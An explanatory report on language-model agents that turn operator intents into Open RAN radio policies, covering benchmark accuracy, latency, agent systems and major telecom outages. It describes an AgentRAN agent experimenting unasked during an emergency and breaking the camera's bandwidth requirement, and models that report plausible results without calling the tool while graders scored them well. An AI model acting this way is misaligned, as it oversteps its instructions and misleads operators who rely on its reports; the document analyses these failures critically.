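The table below shows how often each model found the right cluster among 57 cells in the 150 condition-based requests. The last two columns cover all 4,800 test decisions per model.

| Model | Type | Fresh | Stale | Contradictory | Median time | Within 1 s |
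| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jev-1.13.0 | Hosted decision model | 90.7% | 70.0% | 63.3% | 0.27 s | 99.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Hosted language model | 96.0% | 69.3% | 66.7% | 0.50 s | 97.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Hosted language model | 96.7% | 95.3% | 85.3% | 1.26 s | 17.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | Hosted language model | 88.0% | 73.3% | 62.0% | 2.21 s | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B-JSON | Small model, constrained output | 28.7% | 27.3% | 30.0% | 0.42 s | 100% |
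| AnyJev | Same small model as a decision model | 28.0% | 21.3% | 24.7% | 0.43 s | 97.4% |
| SemIf-Qwen3.5-4B | Same small model as a decision model | 14.0% | 5.3% | 16.7% | 0.36 s | 99.9% |

Guessing among four clusters would be right about 25% of the time, so the small models were more or less useless at reading large tables. Turning the small model into a decision model made it no more accurate. Since the question-and-answer format alone didn't help, Jev's better scores must come from the model behind it.

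On fresh tables, the differences between Jev and the three hosted language models are too small to be sure of. On stale and contradictory tables, GLM-5.3-Flash is well ahead. Jev got only 72.7% right on contradictory tables of three cells, so table size isn't the main difficulty there. Live networks produce late and conflicting reports all the time, so the stale and contradictory results probably matter more than the fresh ones.

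But a language model doesn't need to search the table. A few lines of ordinary code can discard old rows, apply the override rule and find the highest load without error. The model then only has to recognise that the operator means "the most loaded cells". Li and colleagues similarly suggest that the controller select the relevant cells or summarise the measurements beforehand.

Requests that name their cells, such as the stadium request, are much easier. On fresh 57-cell tables, Jev got the entire policy right in 94.7% of all 300 cases. Given its score on the condition-based half, it must have got at least 98.7% of the requests that name cells completely right.

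The researchers count a policy as unsafe if it affects another tenant's traffic or gives critical priority to a tenant with no right to it. With 57 cells, the rates were between 0% and 1%. Jev, GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash produced no unsafe policies, and the worst result was the small constrained model's 1% on contradictory tables. But with 300 cases per condition, a model with a true rate of nearly 1% could easily produce none. The definition is also narrow, so a policy that mistakenly gives the stadium's priority to the hospital zone could count as safe. SemIf chose the wrong cluster in 86% of the condition-based cases on fresh tables, yet only 0.3% of its policies counted as unsafe.

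### The one-second deadline and the queue

Li and colleagues timed the whole path on one workstation running an open-source gNB with a virtual radio, a near-real-time RIC and a simulated A1 interface. They sent 30 live requests through it for each model. Median interpretation time ranged from 0.286 s for Jev to 2.35 s for Qwen3.8-Flash. Transferring the policy over A1 took 15.5 to 19.1 ms, and the E2 control message took 2.4 to 3.1 ms. Interpretation by the model therefore accounts for almost all of the delay before the base station acknowledges a change.

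A model inside the near-real-time RIC meets its deadline if

decision time + E2 time ≤ 1 s.

Using median times, the total is 0.286 + 0.002 = 0.288 s for Jev and 2.352 + 0.003 = 2.355 s for Qwen3.8-Flash. Medians can mislead, because some answers take much longer. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash usually answers in half a second, but its 99th-percentile time was 2.16 s. A designer who puts such a model in the fast loop has to decide what happens if no answer arrives within one second, and the obvious choice is to keep the previous policy.

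It isn't clear that the model needs to run in the near-real-time RIC. The Open RAN specifications provide no way for an intent to enter the near-real-time RIC, and the researchers present this placement as their own proposal. On the standard route, the model runs in the management layer, where the one-second limit doesn't apply, and the operator could send the stadium request hours before the match.

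Speed matters more when many requests arrive together. Suppose that the system can interpret several at once, in parallel slots. The share of its capacity in use is

use = arrival rate × average decision time ÷ number of slots.

With 2 requests a second and 4 slots, a model that takes 0.286 s per request uses 2 × 0.286 ÷ 4 = 14% of capacity. One that takes 2.35 s would need 2 × 2.35 ÷ 4 = 118%. Its four slots finish only 4 ÷ 2.35 = 1.7 requests a second, so the queue grows by 0.3 requests a second. After two and a half minutes, about 45 requests are waiting, and a new one waits about 26 s before the model starts on it.

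Li and colleagues ran this test with 300 live requests. Jev used 14.9% of its capacity. Qwen3.8-Flash went over 100%, although it ran slightly faster that day than in the calculation above, and one request in twenty waited 20 s or more. Waits can be long even below 100%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used only 40%, yet one request in twenty waited at least 6 s, probably because a few very slow calls occupied the slots. Adding slots may not help a local model if they share a processor. AnyJev's median time rose from 0.67 s to 2.38 s as requests came in faster.

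Two requests a second is over 170,000 a day, which no operations team would write by hand. Customers' software or other agents might send that many, so an operator that plans to accept requests from them should do this calculation first.

### Whether users notice a slow model

To find out, Li and colleagues simulated 21 cells on seven sites, with 105 moving phones and handovers between cells. In the standard scenario, which they call the base point, phones move at 30 km/h and a new request arrives about every three seconds. Each policy changes the scheduler weights for one class of traffic, and a simple numerical xApp then fine-tunes the weights every second. They counted how often users in the affected class missed their throughput or delay targets in the two seconds after each request.

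In principle, delay leads to more missed targets. Applying the correct policy after 5 s instead of 0.1 s raised the share of missed targets by 3.9 percentage points. That is about as large as the policies' full benefit, since applying the correct one immediately lowered the share by 4.0 points compared with never changing anything.

The researchers then applied the correct policy after each model's recorded delay, so that only speed differed. At the base point, they could not reliably distinguish any radio penalty from the slower models, relative to Jev, from chance. Users missed fewer targets with GLM-5.3-Flash than with Jev, by 2.45 points, and fewer with Qwen3.8-Flash, by 0.98 points. These gaps are presumably noise, since a longer wait for the right policy is very unlikely to help users. Changing only the order in which the simulator processed simultaneous events moved the GLM gap within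 a range of −2.45 to +0.38 points.

This null result doesn't prove that delay is harmless. In other scenarios, the slow models did increase the share of missed targets by amounts that passed the researchers' tests, 4.7 points for GLM-5.3-Flash in one and 1.1 for Qwen3.8-Flash in another. How fast the phones moved and how often requests arrived had much larger effects, changing that share by up to 17 points.

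For the stadium, a 2.35 s delay at the start is about 0.01% of the six-hour intent. If the model picks the wrong cells and nobody notices, the mistake lasts all six hours. An operator choosing a model for this job should therefore put accuracy first.

The study has several weaknesses. Each scenario uses one simulated set of movements and radio conditions. The researchers checked whether the policies made a measurable difference at each of nine combinations of speed and request rate. Only three passed, too few for a planned test of whether the effect held across conditions. Neither the base point nor any of the nine combinations would have passed under the threshold the researchers had registered in advance. They relaxed the rule twice, though before looking at any model's results. The simulated traffic is all downlink, whereas the stadium cameras send on the uplink. The real control path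 had a single cell and no handovers.

The timings for hosted models also depended on the connection from Sydney and on how busy the provider was. GLM-5.3-Flash answered almost twice as fast in the heaviest load test as in the lightest. The study didn't test large telecom models, document retrieval, or local models with more than 4 billion parameters. An operator that must keep its data in-house therefore can't tell from the study whether a larger local model would be good enough.

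All five authors list the University of Technology Sydney as their affiliation, and none lists TypeSafe or another model maker. The paper has no statement on funding or competing interests. The same five wrote another paper that month about replacing language models with Jev for services at the network edge. They report some results unfavourable to Jev, such as its trouble with contradictory tables. Still, Jev had been public for at most a few weeks, and nobody independent seems to have repeated the comparison.

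### Translating the request or directing the network

In most of these tests, the model only translates each request into a policy. It does this once, and a numerical controller tracks the radio from then on. Some researchers think this underuses language models.

Gajjar and Shah argue that a language model should direct the network and use the numerical controllers as tools. They say that each of today's controllers handles only its own part of the problem. One switches equipment off to save energy while another works to increase throughput, and the two undo each other's work. A controller trained on past traffic may also behave erratically in a situation unlike any in its training data. And no numerical controller can read a vendor's service log and trace a sudden delay to failing hardware.

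In their design, a large language model sets strategy in the slow loop, and smaller ones in the near-real-time loop keep rewriting the goals and limits of the numerical controllers. They don't want a language model to hand out resource blocks every half-millisecond. They would check everything the models produce before it runs, to guard against invented commands. Elkael and colleagues' agents go further and choose control actions themselves.

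The argument about reading text is the strongest of the three, because a log entry or a release note can contain something that no table of measurements shows. The other two depend on a language model settling conflicts and handling unfamiliar situations better than the alternatives, and Gajjar and Shah offer no experiment that compares them. They measured how many tokens an agent uses when it reads logs.

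By contrast, Giwa and colleagues keep the language model in the slow loop, although their paper's title suggests otherwise. The model may only issue commands from a fixed list, and a validator checks the units and limits of each one. xApps handle the fast loop. The researchers also prove that such a loop settles down if every round brings any two possible network states closer together, say by halving the distance between them. They have not shown that a real network meets this condition, and they call doing so a major open problem.

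The numerical controller could be a simple rule or a system that learns. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) surveys controllers that learn by trial and error how an action now affects performance later. That suits radio control, where the results of a change often take time to appear. But the problems with these controllers include late measurements and differences between the simulator they trained in and the real network.

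Li and colleagues tested one version of direct control. Every second, they gave each of their seven models a snapshot of throughput, delay and load in all the cells, and the model set the priorities itself. They compared the share of missed targets with that of the numerical xApp, using either the model's own policy or the correct one. They did this for both the affected class and the whole network, which made 28 comparisons across the seven models. Direct control was not reliably better in any of them and was worse in five. Its average throughput was higher, at 1.46 to 1.56 Mbit/s per phone, compared with 1.39 to 1.47 for the xApp with the model's policy.

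The researchers call this part exploratory and didn't correct for multiple comparisons, so one or two of the five could be due to chance. The test was also narrow because the models received only numbers, which a numerical controller handles well, and no logs or service notes. The test doesn't support replacing the xApp with a language model, but it has no bearing on the argument about reading text.

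For the match, direct control would mean 21,600 calls to the model over six hours, and each call could set a wrong priority. Translation needs one call, and someone can check the result before 17:00. If a vendor sends a notice at half-time that one of the stadium's radios is overheating, the operator can call the model again to write a revised policy for the same numerical controller.

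## How agent systems turn a goal into radio settings

A correct policy has no effect until other software applies it to a radio. Software also has to collect the measurements that the model uses and check afterwards whether the cameras got their 5 Mbit/s. Since 2025, several research groups have built complete systems of this kind around a language model, and at least two have run them on a working 5G base station.

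### One pass through the chain

Most of these systems follow roughly the same steps. For the stadium request, they would go like this:

1. *Read the request.* A language model turns the sentence into fields, such as the cells and the 5 Mbit/s per camera.
2. *Fetch the network's state.* A program collects the current settings and recent KPIs of those cells and adds them to the prompt.
3. *Split the goal.* A managing agent gives each agent below it a smaller goal. One has to find capacity for the cameras, and another has to keep their signal strong enough.
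4. *Choose a tool.* The capacity agent picks a function from the list it may call, such as one that sets a slice's share.
5. *Issue the command.* Ordinary software checks the values and sends them over O1, A1 or E2.
6. *Read the KPIs.* Some seconds or minutes later, the agent receives new measurements.
7. *Correct.* If a camera is getting only 4 Mbit/s, the agent raises the share and goes back to step 6.

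The goal must be split carefully between agents. Elkael and colleagues give the example of a manager that must keep a round trip under 20 ms. The agents below it report that the uplink is congested and the downlink is on average only 43% full, so the manager allows 4 ms for the downlink and 16 ms for the uplink. If it had given both agents the full 20 ms, each could have met its own goal while the round trip took 40 ms.

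### MCP and A2A

Several of these systems use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024, to connect the model to its tools. Machado, Bruno and colleagues (2026) explain how it works in *ORION*. A server on the network side publishes a list of tools, each with a description and the arguments it accepts. The program that runs the model fetches this list and puts it in the prompt. The model replies with the name of a tool and a value for each argument. The program passes these to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result. The passwords for the radio controllers stay on the server, and the operator can switch to another model without rebuilding the connections.

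The Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) carries messages between agents as plain text, files or structured data. In AgentRAN, the system that Elkael and colleagues built, the agents first use MCP to find out which actions are available. They then exchange goals and status reports over A2A, and finally call the control functions through MCP. Mayhoub and colleagues list two other such protocols, so the field hasn't settled on one.

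Both protocols standardise the form of a message but not its content, so a well-formed call that raises the wrong slice's share will go through unless the server rejects it on other grounds.

### AgentRAN's emergency test

AgentRAN comes from Northeastern University and the Japanese operator SoftBank. It arranges agents in a hierarchy by speed, area and layer of the radio software. Slow agents set priorities for the whole network, faster ones set targets for a group of base stations, and dApps inside each base station carry them out.

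The experiment used a small part of this hierarchy, with one manager and two agents below it. All three ran on Claude Sonnet 4 without any training on network data. Each prompt contained the agent's role, its current goal, the last ten KPI samples, its past decisions and the limits on what it could change.

The power agent chose a target signal-to-noise ratio for each device about once a second. A dApp running ordinary code then adjusted the device's transmit power at every uplink slot to reach that target. The scheduling agent set a cap on the throughput of each slice, and another dApp applied it in the scheduler. The power agent could move a target by at most 3 dB per step and had to keep it between −15 and 18 dB. The caps had to be between 3 and 100 Mbit/s. The researchers describe these bounds as part of the prompts, and it isn't clear whether separate code also enforced them.

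The test network consisted of a real 5G base station and three commercial modems in an indoor laboratory. Two of the modems represented home broadband connections, and the third represented battery-powered security cameras.

For the first 300 seconds, each modem got about 20 Mbit/s. Then the operator reported a life-threatening emergency and said the cameras had high priority and needed at least 30 Mbit/s. The manager requested a stronger signal from the power agent and a guaranteed 30 Mbit/s from the scheduling agent. The scheduling agent capped the broadband modems, and the camera's data rate rose to between 30 and 40 Mbit/s. At 600 seconds, the operator said the incident was over and the cameras now needed only 5 Mbit/s and should save battery. The power agent lowered its target by the permitted 3 dB for several steps in a row, eventually saving about 200 milliwatts.

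Elkael and colleagues ran this ten times and judged that the manager's sub-goals contained all the necessary information every time. This is encouraging, but the task was fairly easy because the requests already gave the data rate, which the stadium sentence leaves out. The ten trials also repeated the same three requests, so they show how much the model's answers vary between runs, not how well it handles different wording.

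### The dip near 350 seconds

About 50 seconds into the emergency, the scheduling agent began to return capacity to the broadband modems by raising their cap, apparently because the camera had more than it needed. This worked at first, but then the agent raised the cap too far, and the camera fell below its 30 Mbit/s. When the next measurements showed the shortfall, the agent cut the cap sharply, and the camera recovered.

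Elkael and colleagues present this as effective closed-loop control, which is true of the recovery, but the agent had caused the problem itself. Nobody had asked it to experiment during an emergency. It learned how much it could give away only by exceeding the limit, which in a real incident would have affected the people watching the video.

The agent could stay within its bounds and still break the operator's requirement, because the requirement appeared only in the prompt. Before the emergency, the three modems together were uploading about 60 Mbit/s. If that total stayed the same, the camera's 30 Mbit/s would leave 30 Mbit/s for the other two modems, but the bounds allowed a cap of up to 100 Mbit/s.

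Any controller that learns a limit from feedback can overshoot it, whether or not it uses a language model. The usual protection is a margin. For example, a few lines of code outside the model could forbid any rise in the broadband cap while the camera is below 35 Mbit/s. The delay before the next measurement also matters. The stadium intent has an observation period of 60 seconds, so an agent that relied on those reports could leave the cameras short of bandwidth for a minute before detecting the shortfall.

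No limit on step size is reported for the throughput cap, and the agent was able to undo its mistake in one step. With a limit like the 3 dB rule, the recovery might have taken several steps. For emergency traffic, it would make sense to allow only small steps when the agent takes capacity away and large ones when it gives capacity back.

### Retraining a controller that had gone out of date

In a second experiment, Elkael and colleagues had a language model supervise a conventional predictor. The base station shared part of its spectrum with another operator, which sent an alert whenever interference at one of its own base stations became too strong. Ten times a second, a decision tree (a small model that applies a series of yes-or-no tests) predicted whether an alert would follow within the next second. When it predicted one, another application stopped the device responsible from using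 the 5 MHz of shared spectrum.

The researchers trained the tree on a device moving between north and south, using an emulator that reproduces radio conditions in the laboratory. The tree's predictions were right 97% of the time on that route. When the device turned west into an area that the training data didn't cover, accuracy dropped to 43%. The supervising model detected that alerts were arriving despite the precautions. It then started retraining on fresh data, checked that the new tree was better and put it into service, all without human intervention. The new tree was right 95% of the time on both routes. These figures are averages over ten runs.

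So a language model can notice that a controller is failing and have it replaced. But the 97% and 95% are the decision tree's accuracy, and they don't measure how well a language model chooses radio settings. The other operator also had to suffer interference before the system had the alerts it needed for retraining. And accuracy doesn't distinguish missed alerts, which harm the other operator, from false alarms, which only waste some spectrum.

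The researchers acknowledge that the same network state can lead to slightly different actions, and they rely on feedback and bounds to compensate for the differences. They leave handling impossible requests and setting rules for settling conflicts between agents to future work, and call for more research on whether the network stays stable. They also leave open whether natural-language control can meet the demands of production networks, particularly for safety-critical functions.

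### Fifty queries, ten actions

*MX-AI* (Chatzistefanidis, Leone and colleagues, 2025) reports an apparently larger test, with 50 operational queries. The system scored 4.1 out of 5 for answer quality and got 100% of its actions right. With GPT-4.1, it took 8.8 seconds from prompt to completed action.

The system's agents run in the management layer of an indoor testbed with one base station and three devices. One agent sorts incoming prompts, another answers questions about the network, and another makes changes. Small programs detect changes in the network's configuration and update the index that the agents search, so the agents don't rely on outdated information. The researchers found that improving the retrieval and the tools raised answer quality more than switching models did.

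Only 10 of the 50 queries asked for an action, and the other 40 were questions. Several of the published examples, such as creating a test network or deleting a terminal, have little to do with radio settings. But one example, which sets a slice's guaranteed and maximum throughput to 10 Mbit/s, resembles the stadium case.

Six of the seven models tested got all ten actions right, including a 3-billion-parameter model that averaged only 1.9 out of 5 on the questions. The seventh, Mistral 7B, couldn't use the tools and got none right. The actions were probably too easy to separate good models from poor ones among those that could use the tools.

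The 8.8 seconds come from eight steps of about 1.1 seconds each, so a longer chain of agents takes more time. The researchers conclude that their agents match expert operators, but they compared how long agents and people took to start an action, which is only part of an expert's job. Two of the researchers work for BubbleRAN, the company whose commercial platform the system runs on.

### An energy target and nothing else

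*Intent-Based Network for RAN Management with Large Language Models* (Bimo, Canaveras Galdon and colleagues, 2025) tests agents that set transmit power in a commercial simulator with two base stations and 18 stationary phones. The operator's goal, written as a record based on 3GPP's TS 28.312, was an energy efficiency above 800,000 bits per joule. One agent reviewed past attempts, and another chose the next power setting and sent it over O1. Both used Llama 3.1 70B.

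In one run, the agent cut the power by a factor of about 80 in four rounds, from about 30 dBm (1 watt) to 11 dBm (roughly 13 milliwatts). Efficiency rose about 4%, from around 770,000 to 800,000 bits per joule.

The results include power and efficiency but not coverage, so an engineer can't tell from them what happened to the phones with the weakest signal. Bits per joule offers some protection because it falls if the cell delivers much less data for the same energy, but a few phones at the edge of the cell could lose service without changing it much. The example goal had no second target to protect those phones. ETSI's example of an intent that specifies only lower energy use has the same gap.

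The agent reached its target in six of seven attempts. It gave up on the seventh, which seems right because the target was slightly beyond what the equipment could deliver.

When the researchers gave the model all the performance measurements at once, it sometimes invented things or interpreted the measurements inconsistently. The simulator's averaged measurements also often failed to reflect the true state of the network. Bimo and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which a misleading average leads the model to make a poor change, and the model then bases its next change on another misleading average.

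### What the model is allowed to write

*Objective-Aware Policy Orchestration for O-RAN Service Provisioning* (2026) argues that an unconstrained language model should not change a network's configuration directly, because its actions may be infeasible or unsafe. Four other systems restrict the model to writing the values of a policy, a contract, a tool call or program code, depending on the system.

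**Policy values.** A1gent is the system that Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Open RAN*, propose (they are not the Li and colleagues of the RANIntent study). The xApps define which fields a policy has, and the model in the management layer fills in the values. Some values come from a formula. For the step by which the system shifts handovers from a busy cell to a quieter one, the formula is

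step in dB = 0.5 + w × (1.5 − 0.5).

With a weight w between 0 and 1, the step always lies between 0.5 and 1.5 dB. Other code limits the total shift to 6 dB in either direction and enforces waiting times between changes. If the model's output is late or invalid, a simple rule supplies the values instead, and the xApps keep working with the last policy they received.

The researchers describe the fast loop as deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same action. But their xApps also query a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, for suggestions. In the published algorithm, the energy xApp can propose switching off a cell either when the measurements show that it is idle or when the model recommends it. Later checks may block the proposal, but the model still influences more than the policy values.

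The test simulated a traffic surge with nine cells and 20 phones, based on 4G defaults. During the emergency phase, the speed that nine in ten measurements exceeded rose 20%, from 0.280 to 0.336 Mbit/s, while the speed that only one in ten exceeded fell from 2.23 to 1.08 Mbit/s. The researchers intended this trade-off, and an operator might accept it in an emergency. However, they compared A1gent with an ordinary handover rule and not with the same xApps running on fixed values, so the language model may have contributed little or nothing to the improvement.

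*Contract-based Agentic Intent Framework for Network Slicing in O-RAN* (2026) presents CAIF, in which agents fill in a formal contract based on TM Forum's TMF921. The contract includes mandatory KPIs with measurable limits and specifies the control mechanism to use, in this case a policy ratio that sets a slice's share of radio resources. It also lists the eligible clusters in a simple form, so that fast applications can read them without processing the whole document. According to Li and colleagues' RANIntent study, CAIF then sends the resulting policy to the near-real-time controller. The mandatory fields keep a missing target from going unnoticed, but an incorrect target can still go undetected.

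In ORION, the model calls a single MCP tool that books a slice. The tool's fields come from CAMARA, a project of the Linux Foundation and the GSMA that defines common network interfaces for outside software. The model must leave optional fields empty if the request doesn't mention them, which should reduce guessing. Ordinary code fills in standard values later.

An xApp then divides the requested throughput by the cell's maximum capacity to get the slice's share. With all twelve stadium cameras in one cell, that gives 40%, even when interference raises the real need to 60%. The design includes a loop that would correct the share from measurements, but the researchers didn't test it, so their results stop at step 5 of the chain.

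Machado and colleagues tested eight models on 100 requests, using an emulated base station. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 produced a policy for every request, and the small GPT-5 Nano did so for 97. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced one for only 17, and two Qwen3 models for 8 and 3. The Qwen models usually wrote a plausible answer in text without calling the tool. The web service still returned its normal success code, so a program that checked only the code would have treated the slice as created.

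Automatic grading can miss this too. Machado and colleagues asked another language model to score each model's use of the tool from 0 to 1. The Qwen3 model that created only 3 of the 100 policies averaged 0.79, while GPT-5, which created all 100, averaged 0.75. The grading model gave credit for sensible-looking values even in answers that created no policy.

The 100% for GPT-5 also means only that it always produced a policy. The researchers checked the slice type against a reference answer, and GPT-5 got it right 96 times. They relied on the judge for the other values.

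Sonnet 4.5 failed partly because it rejected the empty optional fields. Its predecessor, Sonnet 4, ran all of AgentRAN's agents with no such trouble reported. A model's success with one set of tools is evidently a poor predictor of how it or its successor will do with another, so an operator should repeat the tests whenever the model or the tools change. Newer models have since replaced all of these and may call tools more reliably.

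**Scheduler code.** ALLSTaR, an earlier system from the AgentRAN group, gives the language model the most freedom. According to Elkael and colleagues, it generates schedulers from algorithms in academic papers, tests them over the air on a 5G testbed, and combines the best into new ones that suit an operator's goal. The finished scheduler runs as a dApp in the distributed unit and doesn't wait for a language model for each decision.

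Code is much harder to check than a number. Software can reject a slice share of 140% immediately, but a faulty scheduler might work well with three test devices and starve some users when 300 are waiting. An over-the-air test will reveal such a fault only if it includes the conditions that cause it. But engineers can read the code and test it for as long as they like before using it, which they can't do with an answer that a model will give during the match.

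### How far the tests go

| System | Network | Devices | Tests | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentRAN, emergency | Real radio, indoors | 3 | 10 runs of the same 3 requests | Sub-goals correct in all 10 |
| MX-AI, actions | Indoor testbed | 3 | 10 actions | All correct with 6 of 7 models |
| Energy-saving system | Simulator | 18 | 7 attempts | 6 reached the target |
| A1gent | Simulator | 20 | 1 surge scenario | Slowest users faster, fastest users slower |
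| ORION | Emulated base station | None | 100 requests for each of 8 models | 3 to 100 policies created |

In every row, the people who built the system also designed the test and judged the outcome. None of the tests involved a public network or thousands of moving phones. The tests show that the chain can work, but not that it fails rarely enough.

A perfect score on a small test leaves room for a surprisingly high failure rate. If a system fails with probability p each time, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 50 successes in 50 trials, the highest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence follows from

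(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058.

MX-AI reports 50 queries and 100% correct actions, but with only ten actions tested, the true failure rate could be as high as about 26%. Fifty actions without a failure would lower that limit to about 6%, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000.

At a failure rate of 6%, about 1,800 of T-Mobile's 30,000 antenna adjustments during the January storm would have been wrong, and even at 0.1%, 30 would have been. The calculation also holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the real work. An operator who has tested three clear requests ten times each still knows little about how the system will handle the next request, which may be badly worded.

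Few researchers test badly worded requests. Experts checked ORION's 100 requests for ambiguity before the test, and the RANIntent benchmark excludes cases that two models interpreted differently. Veronese, Zhang and colleagues at the French operator Orange and Université Paris-Saclay did test such requests, in *AICOM*. Their system configures the 5G core rather than the radio, but the first steps are the same. They phrased a request for a new slice in ten styles, including ambiguous, uncertain and extremely long-winded ones.

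Qwen3 32B produced a correct configuration 96.3% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash only 66.3%, mostly because Gemini asked for more information in 30.2% of cases, which counted as failure. The two models produced wrong results about equally often, at 3.0% for Qwen and 3.5% for Gemini. Asking questions seems to have been unnecessary on this test because every request had the same purpose, so a model that guessed what an unclear one meant was usually right. In a real operations centre, the same words could mean different things. Veronese and colleagues say that for an operator, doing nothing is better than making a wrong change.

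In another test, an agent had to update the name of a data network, a change that affects several core functions at once. With written instructions, it succeeded in all 100 runs. A fixed script did too, and was faster and cheaper. Without instructions, the agent never completed the update. On average it configured 44% of the functions correctly, which would have left a live network with some functions on the new setting and the rest on the old one.

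## How a wrong change spreads through a live network

The harm from a wrong change depends largely on where in the network someone makes it. If an agent gives the cameras too small a share in the eight stadium cells, the damage is roughly limited to the area those cells cover. In July 2022, staff at the Canadian operator Rogers deleted one filter from a set of routers, and more than 12 million customers lost service, according to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024).

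### From one cell to its neighbours, or to thousands

A radio error usually weakens with distance. Suppose that an energy-saving agent switches off one cell and its users move to the six cells around it. They are now further from a mast, so assume that each needs twice as many PRBs as before. (All the figures in this example are invented.) If every cell was using 60% of its PRBs, each neighbour takes on 2 × 60 ÷ 6 = 20 percentage points and rises to 80%, which it can handle. If every cell was at 80%, each neighbour would need

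80 + 2 × 80 ÷ 6 ≈ 107%

of its PRBs, and some users would have to wait. An agent could therefore try the change at noon, find nothing wrong, and overload six cells with it at eight in the evening.

Load-balancing software might then push the excess out to the next ring. Each of the twelve cells there would take on 2 × (6 × 6.7) ÷ 12 ≈ 7 points and end up at 87%, so the disturbance would stop after two rings. Real cells are less regular, but each ring generally has more spare capacity than the one inside it.

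That only works if the outer cells have spare capacity. If the agent switches off every seventh cell in the city, so that each remaining cell borders exactly one that is off, the load on every remaining cell rises to 107% of its capacity and no ring can take the excess.

Copying settings between cells can spread a wrong change. Engineers keep templates for types of cell, such as city centre or motorway, and software copies a template's values to every cell of that type. An agent that should raise the emergency slice's minimum share from 10% to 30% in eight stadium cells might edit the template instead, which could cover 4,000 cells. If other users may borrow the slice's idle blocks, hardly anyone will notice. If the slice reserves them outright, everyone else's share drops from 90% to 70% of the blocks, a 22% cut, mostly in cells where no emergency camera is running. A format check would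 not catch this mistake, because 30% is a valid value in every cell. An agent can also make the same change without a template, by calling the same tool 4,000 times.

### Six outages that reached far beyond one cell

Calls and data from all these cells travel over transport links to the core. A mistake in a shared link or a shared part of the core can therefore stop service in thousands of cells whose own settings are fine.

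Six large outages since 2022 give some idea of the scale. The evidence is best for AT&T, where the US regulator, the FCC, published its *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024), and for Rogers, where the consultancy Xona Partners assessed the outage for the Canadian regulator. The Optus figures for 2023 are best treated as rough because they come from the World Socialist Web Site (2025), a partisan outlet. The Telstra figures are the company's own, from the two days of the outage.

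| Outage | Who lost service | Duration | Emergency calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rogers, July 2022 | Over 12 million mobile and fixed-line customers | About 26 hours | Many failed; the public report withholds the figures |
| Optus, November 2023 | Millions of customers | 16 hours | 2,500 people could not get through |
| AT&T, February 2024 | All voice and 5G data users, with over 125 million registered devices | At least 12 hours | Over 25,000 blocked |
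| Optus, September 2025 | Emergency callers in several states and territories | Almost 14 hours | About 75% of over 600 failed |
| Verizon, January 2026 | Millions of customers | At least 10 hours | Some customers reported failures |
| Telstra, July 2026 | Mobile users nationwide | 11.5 hours; emergency calls were affected into the next day | 639 welfare checks after failed calls |

None of the known causes was a radio setting, partly because regulators investigate the largest failures, and a bad handover margin in one suburb rarely gets a public report.

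### AT&T: three minutes to fail, ten hours to reconnect

At 2:42 in the morning, during routine maintenance, an AT&T employee added a new piece of equipment to the live network to expand its capacity. The equipment was misconfigured. The next system in line had no control to contain the error and passed it further into the network. To keep the fault from spreading, an automatic protection then cut the towers off from the systems that process voice and 5G data. This disconnected every device three minutes after the change.

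AT&T's procedures required a second person to check the configuration, but nobody did. One employee made the error and another loaded it into the network, with no control to confirm approval first. Laboratory tests had also missed the problem. The FCC counted more than 92 million blocked voice calls. In a later notice, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers* (2024), the FCC judged that established practices, all of which had existed for almost a decade or more, would probably have prevented or limited the outage.

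Engineers took nearly two hours to remove the faulty equipment, but congestion and related problems lasted more than ten hours after that. Every phone had to register with the network again, and they all tried at once. A registration system that handled 10,000 devices a second would need 12,500 seconds, or about three and a half hours, to register 125 million of them, even if each succeeded at the first attempt. In practice, devices that get no answer try again, which lengthens the queue. So even if an operator restores the old configuration quickly, most of the outage can come afterward.

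AT&T towers that were still working also made it harder to reach emergency services. A phone that shows "SOS" has no normal service but can usually still make emergency calls. During the outage, these calls went through if the phone had attached to another company's tower, but failed if it had attached to one of AT&T's, because the voice service behind the tower was down.

### Rogers: a risk rating that fell with each success

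Routers exchange information about which destinations they can reach. At Rogers, a filter on the distribution routers, which sit between the access networks and the core, limited how much of this information they passed on. Staff deleted the filter while tidying up the configuration. The distribution routers then flooded the core routers with routes. The core routers had no limit on how many routes they would accept, and they began to fail within two minutes. Xona Partners found that such a limit could have prevented the failure, and Rogers has since added one.

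The deletion was part of the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade. Rogers had first rated the work high risk. Its risk algorithm lowered the rating because earlier changes had succeeded, so later changes were rated medium, and the one that included the deletion was rated low. The low rating exempted it from extra scrutiny, approval by more senior staff and laboratory testing.

Even if all the phases had been alike, five successes in five attempts would be weak evidence, because they are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 45%, by the same calculation as for MX-AI's ten actions. The phases also differed, so success in the earlier ones didn't show what would happen when someone deleted a filter. An operator could easily repeat this mistake with an agent by relaxing the checks after a few months of good results, just as the agent starts on a new kind of change.

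The damage was so wide because mobile and fixed-line services shared one core. Xona Partners describe this as a common design that trades cost against resilience. Afterwards, Rogers decided to separate the two, at a planned cost of $261 million.

The shared core also carried the network that engineers used to manage the equipment, so they lost remote access to the routers they had to repair, and Rogers had to send people to the sites. Many of its staff could not phone each other because their phones used the Rogers network, so the company had to distribute SIM cards from competitors.

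Engineers took about 14 hours to find the cause. They had made several changes that night and did not know which one to reverse. They focused at first on the core routers, which had crashed, but the error was in the distribution routers.

Rogers had learned after an outage in April 2021 to let phones back onto the network gradually, and reconnection went better this time than it later did at AT&T. But the radio network had stayed on while the core was down, and many phones did not switch to a competitor's network to call 911.

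### Optus: a cautious step and three reviewers

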